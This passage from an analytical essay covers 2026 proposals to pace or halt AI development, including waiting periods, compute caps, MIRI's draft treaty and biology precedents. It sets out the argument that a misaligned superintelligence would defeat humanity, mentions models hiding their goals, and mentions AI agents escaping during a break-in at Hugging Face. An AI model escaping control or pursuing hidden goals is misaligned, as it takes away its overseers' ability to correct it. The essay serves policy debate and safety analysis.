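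| Cap on research compute | How much computing goes into improving AI | Which computing counts as research | Depends on the cap |
| Safety case | Training or using a model until its developer has shown that it is safe | Whether the developer's argument is sound | Depends on how hard safety is to show |

These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. He generously assumes that the longer waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The 14-day figures depend on the company keeping to the rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. He thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, which is of the same order. Nobody can check any of these numbers against experience, because AI has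 never automated its own development.

It may seem odd that a wait of up to 90 days postpones automated research by only about two months, even when it applies again and again. The reason is that research doesn't stop during the wait. The company carries on with its previous model. Let v₁ be the speed of research with the old model and v₂ the speed with the new one. A wait of T days then costs

T × (1 − v₁/v₂)

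days of progress, which is always less than T. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 75-day wait costs 25 days. If it would double the speed, the wait costs about 37 days, and if it would make research ten times as fast, 67 days.

A waiting period has little effect until AI contributes substantially to research, and it slows progress most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. This is useful in a rule meant to limit the pace of AI development. The losses also add up over successive models, which helps explain why the later milestone moves further than the earlier one.

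A company could weaken the rule by improving its model in many small steps, so that no version is "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also describe some capability research as safety research, which Anthropic's own 14-day rule exempts. The two kinds of research overlap so much that a company could do this without being dishonest.

The estimate for the pretraining delay is the most discouraging because, if Lifland is roughly right, the six weeks would hardly postpone dangerous capabilities. The delay's value would then have to come from what Anthropic does with that time. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and commercially it may be.

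Lifland's group welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and it would rather cap research compute than rely on safety cases. Its researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so under safety cases companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). To enforce a compute cap, a regulator has to know what the chips are doing. That is hard, but chips are physical machines, and checking how they are used is more tractable than finding out whether a model has hidden goals.

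This is a strong argument for starting with caps but a weaker one against using safety cases at all, since somebody has to judge whether a model is safe before a cap can be lifted. A fixed cap also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, then after 16 months the same cap will permit work that would originally have taken four times as much compute. The regulator would have to lower the cap repeatedly to keep it equally strict.

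### Supporters, opponents and suspicions

Some of Amodei's competitors agreed with him. The day before his first essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. Altman then endorsed pacing and promised to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

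They gave up little by agreeing. Altman's firm promise was about evaluators, not speed, and according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI had another reason to slow down, since it was so short of compute in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan.

OpenAI went further on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared standards that would require safeguards to be in place before models reach given thresholds of capability. They also want limits, which they expect to evolve, on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Pacing affects when a given system arrives, whereas a limit relative to people could rule that system out for as long as human abilities stay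 the same. They also write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Donald Trump dismissed the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Mark Zuckerberg told the companies to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed a slowdown. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Huang and Amodei had disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Huang sells the chips whose export Amodei wants to restrict. Chinese state media were also hostile, which is unsurprising because the plan asks Beijing to cooperate on safety while Washington denies it the best chips.

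David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he has no business running Anthropic. Sacks uses the inference from "it could kill us" to "stop" to discredit the warning. The inference is missing the same premises as before, and in particular Sacks would have to show that the danger would be smaller if Amodei stopped while his competitors continued.

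Other critics suspect that the call for a slowdown serves Anthropic, which has a lot of money at stake. The company went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record, and Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. One critic joked that Anthropic had missed its training schedule by six weeks and rebranded the delay as moral restraint. However, Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus in October that it was postponing pretraining to protect the model from theft. So it did not invent the security explanation for the essay, though that explanation still came from the company itself.

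If the proposed law's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary version does, it would slow whichever company is ahead and let the others gain ground. The law would therefore help Anthropic only when it is behind. Its competitors can work this out too, so a self-interested motive is possible but far from obvious.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI judges Anthropic by what it lobbies for, which is a better test. He calls the November essay very good, but points out that the only federal bill the company has promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would override certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe is imminent, which is nearly the reverse of what Amodei now recommends. Amodei says he will make his five principles one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts Anthropic will keep opposing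 strong laws. He suggests writing the bill the essay describes to see whether the company supports it.

Another fair complaint is that nobody has said how much progress should slow. Amodei wrote in September that progress "will still seem fast". Within two months Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and one of its product managers said the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". This doesn't break a promise, because Amodei never named a rate. If AI makes research twice as fast and pacing removes a quarter of that speed, progress is slower than it would have been but still 50% faster than before, so it could accurately be described as either a slowdown or an acceleration.

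Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects on these grounds, arguing that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Bernie Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. He and Greg Casar responded to the November essay by promoting their ban. Lifland says the essay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough.

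By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the five principles. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Anthropic also has to decide that month whether its security and alignment have improved enough to start training its next model.

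## The case for halting some research

Under Amodei's proposed rule, a company that cannot show its model is safe has to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think no company could honestly show this for a superintelligence with any method now known, and that work towards one therefore has to stop everywhere. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They made their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

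### If anyone builds it

The book's title leaves out the conditions on its claim. According to *Book Review*, the full claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence using anything close to current techniques, under anything like present conditions. The reviewer agrees, but would put "probably" before "dies".

The argument begins with training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what goal a system has, or set them to give it a chosen goal, so a system may behave well in training for reasons its developers never intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favoured people who enjoyed energy-rich food. Those people's descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which someone who knew only what natural selection rewarded would not have predicted. Yudkowsky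 and Soares think developers are in the same position when they try to predict what goals a superintelligence would have.

They then argue that almost any goal the AI had would be bad for people, even if it didn't hate anyone. It would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, it would have a reason to stop people from building a rival, and it would be clever enough to defeat them.

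Developers can correct such faults in weak models, but they cannot correct the first model able to defeat them, and experiments on weaker models do not show how a model behaves once it has that ability. Yudkowsky and Soares see no alignment method that comes close to working the first time. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) calls loss of control "the default outcome". They consider this outcome easy to predict, even though the next few years of AI are not, and they do not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive.

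Lawfare objects that the thesis depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. The last question matters most for policy. If AI systems first fail in alarming but survivable ways, people may learn a lot from those failures. The break-in at Hugging Face was such a failure, though OpenAI's later repairs dealt only with how agents escape, not why they try.

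Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a start-up that aims to automate work, make a different objection, that nothing could count as evidence against the case for doom. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) treats the book as the nearest thing to a canonical version of that case. The objection has some merit. If a misbehaving model confirms the theory and a well-behaved one is merely too weak to show its true goals, no experiment on today's models can refute it. But the same would be true of any theory about systems that nobody can safely test, so the objection is as much a reason to distrust anyone who is certain of safety as it is to be less certain of doom.

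### What the argument adds to the warning

Someone who says only that AI could kill everyone has not claimed any of the following:

- Catastrophe is the expected result of building superintelligence with current methods, and no longer one possibility among several.
- Safety research will not change this in the time available.
- Nobody can win the race, because a superintelligence would kill the people who built it as well.
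- People can recognise the work that leads to superintelligence and stop it.

If the first two claims are true, mitigation removes almost none of the risk (r is close to zero) and careful developers are about as dangerous as careless ones (q is about equal to p). In the earlier comparison, attempting a halt is then safer than careful development whenever s, the halt's chance of holding, is greater than r. For example, an attempted halt with a one-in-ten chance of holding would be better than mitigation that removes a twentieth of the risk.

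Two governments that both believed the third claim would have no reason to race, because neither would expect to control the superintelligence it built. But a government that gives itself even odds of controlling one may still want to be first, and an agreement has to bind that government too. People who accept the argument therefore still ask for inspections and, as a last resort, force.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from a much weaker claim. Scher and colleagues belong to MIRI's technical governance team and share MIRI's pessimism, but they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and vastly less deadly. Far more people can accept this premise, but it does not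 by itself favour a halt over milder measures. The case for a halt also depends on their judgement that alignment is not on track.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. The book's website has an earlier sketch, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, offered in response to members of Congress who had asked for concrete proposals, with the caveat "We are not policy experts".

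The United States and China would sign first and make up an Executive Council, and other countries would join later. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect data centres and update the rules. Training rules would depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses.

| Training | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site |
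| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, except for authorised purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine |
| More than 10²³ further operations on a model that already exists | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took about six times as much computation as the limit would allow. Scher and colleagues set it so low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same computation by the time any agreement takes effect. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody knows how.

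Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that much computing power, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Sixteen H100s at full speed perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be very slow.

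People could keep using existing models, companies could keep selling access to them, and chip owners would keep their chips.

### Why limiting chips would not be enough

Two years is a long time to hide a training run, but the run would take that long only with the algorithms of 2025. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days. After a little over four years, training such a model would take fewer than 10²² operations, so nobody would have to report it.

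The inspectors could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored chips just as fast. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of a chip after four. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by then the inspectors would have to monitor people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

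Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, a gain that would ordinarily take nearly two years. A completely different kind of AI might need few chips.

The draft therefore restricts research as well. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to train
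- ways to train a model across many scattered sites, or otherwise outside monitored facilities
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they would have to prevent. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching it. The draft permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science, climate models and robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

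Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They hope the damage will be negligible outside AI, "even if it must be somewhat broad within AI". This is a considerable admission, because most of what a university machine learning group publishes is an attempt to get better results from the same computation, and much of that would need at least a review. Although the draft is aimed at superintelligence, in practice it would govern a large part of an academic field.

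### How anyone would check

Chips are the easier half to control, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each country would have 120 days to move its large clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, updated every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would show what the chips were doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could make large training runs impractical by allowing only slow connections. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

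Ideas are harder to inspect. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and be stationed inside organisations that could be hiding something. Whistleblowers would get protection and, if needed, asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that only hundreds of them are critical. They concede that a few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

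A government would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. China and the United States would be the council's only members at first, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country monitor the other with its own intelligence services. It also lets any signatory act alone, as a last resort, if it has credible evidence that a project is aimed at superintelligence. The permitted actions against the project range from cyber sabotage to air strikes, and the other signatories promise not to treat them as aggression. China and the United States, both nuclear powers, would have to trust this promise even while one was bombing the other's data centre.

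The models already in use pose a newer difficulty. Scher and colleagues could leave them running because, in August 2025, the models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warned that once models could do so, inspectors would have to monitor what people used them for, which is far more intrusive. METR has since reportedly attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up in research to AI, so an agreement signed now would probably need that monitoring from the first day.

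Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk through their company Gladstone AI, consider a treaty unrealistic. In Shapira's recorded interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says that the Senate would have to ratify it and that the technology to confidently check China's compliance does not exist yet. The draft partly addresses the compliance problem by requiring operators to switch off whatever inspectors cannot verify, though that could be a great deal. On ratification, MIRI replies that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis suddenly creates it. The Harrises also expect a crisis, with a large death toll, after which Trump and Xi would negotiate a slowdown directly.

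### How long it would last

The agreement has no end date and is meant to last until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include years of successes in alignment research and an established consensus that the field's methods would work on a superintelligence. They accept that a five-year pause might lower the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last much longer in case five years is too short, since governments can end a long halt early if alignment turns out to be easier than feared.

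A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them unusable. It would also remain a legitimate target if it then tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions to get a nuclear bomb, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a reason to make leaving harder.

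### Other calls for a halt

Most people who want to stop some AI work have not endorsed anything so detailed. The superintelligence statement of October 2025, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, describes no means of enforcement. Scher and colleagues offer their draft as one way to carry it out. Someone could sign the statement and still reject inspections of university laboratories.

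PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency would permit the training of powerful general AI systems only if somebody could guarantee their safety. PauseAI sometimes asks for much less in public. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause, Yeni Şafak reports.

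Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told a conference in New York in November that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). He had advised several AI companies on safety until a few hours before he spoke. He now wants "a more blunt intervention", an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. They could spend the time making those models more reliable and helping to repair critical infrastructure.

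The AI Futures Project treats a stop as a first step. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed in July 2026 that superintelligence be delayed until 2040, because it believes people can slow its arrival but not prevent it. By December, Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research and development while it negotiated with China. He cites MIRI's draft and his own group's plan as examples of a suitable deal.

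| Proposal | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general models | Somebody can guarantee their safety |
| Hendrycks | The biggest training runs, except for narrow models | No date |
| Lifland | AI research and development, starting in the United States | A deal with China, or the failure of talks |
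| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research on better algorithms and AI chips | The United States and China agree that it is safe to resume |

Only the last two proposals would clearly stop research other than the training of large models, and Lifland's pause might end within a year or so. An argument against MIRI's draft may therefore not apply to Hendrycks's proposal.

### Would it take a surveillance state?

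Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who was on the same panel as Hendrycks, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

This seems exaggerated as an answer to Hendrycks. Only a handful of companies can do the biggest training runs, and they do them in enormous buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Governments already watch some industries this closely without watching everyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present.

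Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer a ban lasts, because as algorithms improve, governments have to monitor either more and more computers or the people who might improve the algorithms. Scher and colleagues choose the second option, which would involve interviewing several thousand specialists and tracking their jobs. This would seriously intrude on the lives of people who have done nothing wrong, though it is far from exhaustive surveillance, and in China an unaccountable government would carry it out.

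They concede that their agreement could help authoritarians but reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, perhaps only ten people, could hold unrivalled power. This reply fits poorly with their main argument, which is that nobody is about to align a superintelligence and so nobody would control one. It works better as a reply to someone more optimistic about alignment, who ought to worry about tyranny with or without the agreement.

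### Which research is forbidden?

Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a way to train a scan-reading model on a tenth of the usual data. The draft encourages research on medical diagnosis, but if the same method works on language models, it also makes superintelligence easier to build. The laboratory could not know which kind of research it was doing until it had the result, and by then several people would know the method.

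The draft leaves such cases to officials, who could revise the categories and answer researchers' questions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries immediately for up to 30 days. American officials already make similar decisions about nuclear secrets. But nuclear weapons research has few civilian uses outside energy, whereas a better training method is useful in nearly every field that has data. Scher and colleagues admit that even their definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to exclude things like spellcheckers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also acknowledges that benign AI is hard to distinguish from dangerous AI when checking compliance.

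Nora Belrose's worry that safety researchers would learn less from old models also applies here. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and researchers could still study the models of 2026, but a halt meant to give alignment research time would make that research less productive.

The draft's clearest rule, which prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, is also its crudest. A developer can count operations in advance and know whether a run is legal, but most models above the limit are harmless today. Scher and colleagues accept many unnecessary prohibitions to get a limit that inspectors can check.

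### Bans that outlast their reasons

A halt could also go on too long. Under the draft, the Executive Council makes changes only by consensus, which Scher and colleagues present as protection against pressure to relax the limits too early. The same rule would make it just as hard to relax the limits after they had become pointless. Even if American scientists were satisfied that alignment was solved, the ban would stay if the Chinese government disagreed or preferred a world without American superintelligence.

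The conditions for lifting the halt are also demanding. It may be impossible to reach a consensus that alignment methods would work on a superintelligence without building something close to one. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this difficulty is inherent in the problem, and that they object to going ahead without such confidence. But it means that supporters cannot promise the halt will be temporary, only that they will look for a way to end it.

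The draft agreement requires a review conference every three years, where governments could reconsider it but would not have to. An automatic expiry date would put the burden on whoever wanted to extend it, but companies would also know when to have their next training runs ready. In any case, the agreement seems more likely to collapse than to become permanent. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence first.

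### Freedom of inquiry

Scientists usually claim the right to study whatever they like, and societies have mostly benefited from letting them, but that right has never covered every experiment. Since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, researchers have needed the consent of the people they experiment on. If a failed experiment could kill everyone, everyone is a subject of it, and hardly anyone has consented. Someone who accepts that AI is an existential risk therefore cannot easily defend training a superintelligence as free inquiry.

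This argument applies much better to dangerous experiments than to ideas. A paper about a more efficient algorithm harms nobody until someone else uses the algorithm, but the draft would forbid publishing or teaching it. Scher and colleagues point to the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether that law is compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

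They also cite the export rules that treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996. This example is weak support for restricting software, because strong cryptography spread around the world anyway and now protects people's bank accounts.

### Two precedents from biology

Biologists have twice agreed not to do research that many of them could have done. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. They could not enforce the moratorium and nobody inspected laboratories, but Berg later recalled that researchers universally observed it.

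The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months, until about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. Their guidelines required stricter containment for more hazardous experiments and ruled out a few, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, as Scher and colleagues note. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, when the feared hazards had not appeared.

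The delay did the field little visible harm. Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Its scientists and their partners produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982.

The second case is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, because it concerns something nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. They thought building one would take at least a decade. They wrote that nobody should create one, and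 funders should not pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

They did not ask anyone to stop making mirror-image molecules, some of which might be good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed how far short of a living mirror cell the research should stop. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, and a mirror-image ribosome would make such medicines easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. The research is therefore hard to divide into what to allow and what to stop, even though its end point is unusually clear. It is too early to judge compliance, since nobody was close to being able to break the rule.

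### How AI differs

Researchers gave up little by holding back in both cases. In 1974 no company was selling anything made with recombinant DNA, and scientists who waited risked little more than publishing second. There is no market for mirror bacteria. Anthropic's investors, by contrast, are paying largely for the expectation of better models. An appeal to conscience was enough to stop the biologists, but a halt to AI research would have to be legally imposed on some of the world's most valuable companies.

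The number of people involved depends on what the law forbids. Very few companies can train a frontier model, so a pause on the biggest training runs would involve fewer parties than the 1974 moratorium did. A ban on better algorithms would involve far more, because about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

The biologists could also say precisely what they were giving up, because a researcher knows whether she is putting a toxin gene into a bacterium. Nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, and a company could produce one while trying to build a slightly better programming assistant. Because the threshold is unknown, a rule has to set its limit well below it, which prohibits much harmless work.

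Prohibiting fully autonomous recursive self-improvement would be closer to the mirror-bacteria model. Amodei, who rejects a halt, calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any AI company and says that no AI can do it yet. Casar wants his bill to forbid it too. An opponent and a supporter of a broader ban therefore object to nearly the same act, and nobody would have to give up a product if it were forbidden. They would still have to decide where it begins, because companies have used AI for years to write code that filters their training data, and Amodei describes a spectrum between that and full autonomy.
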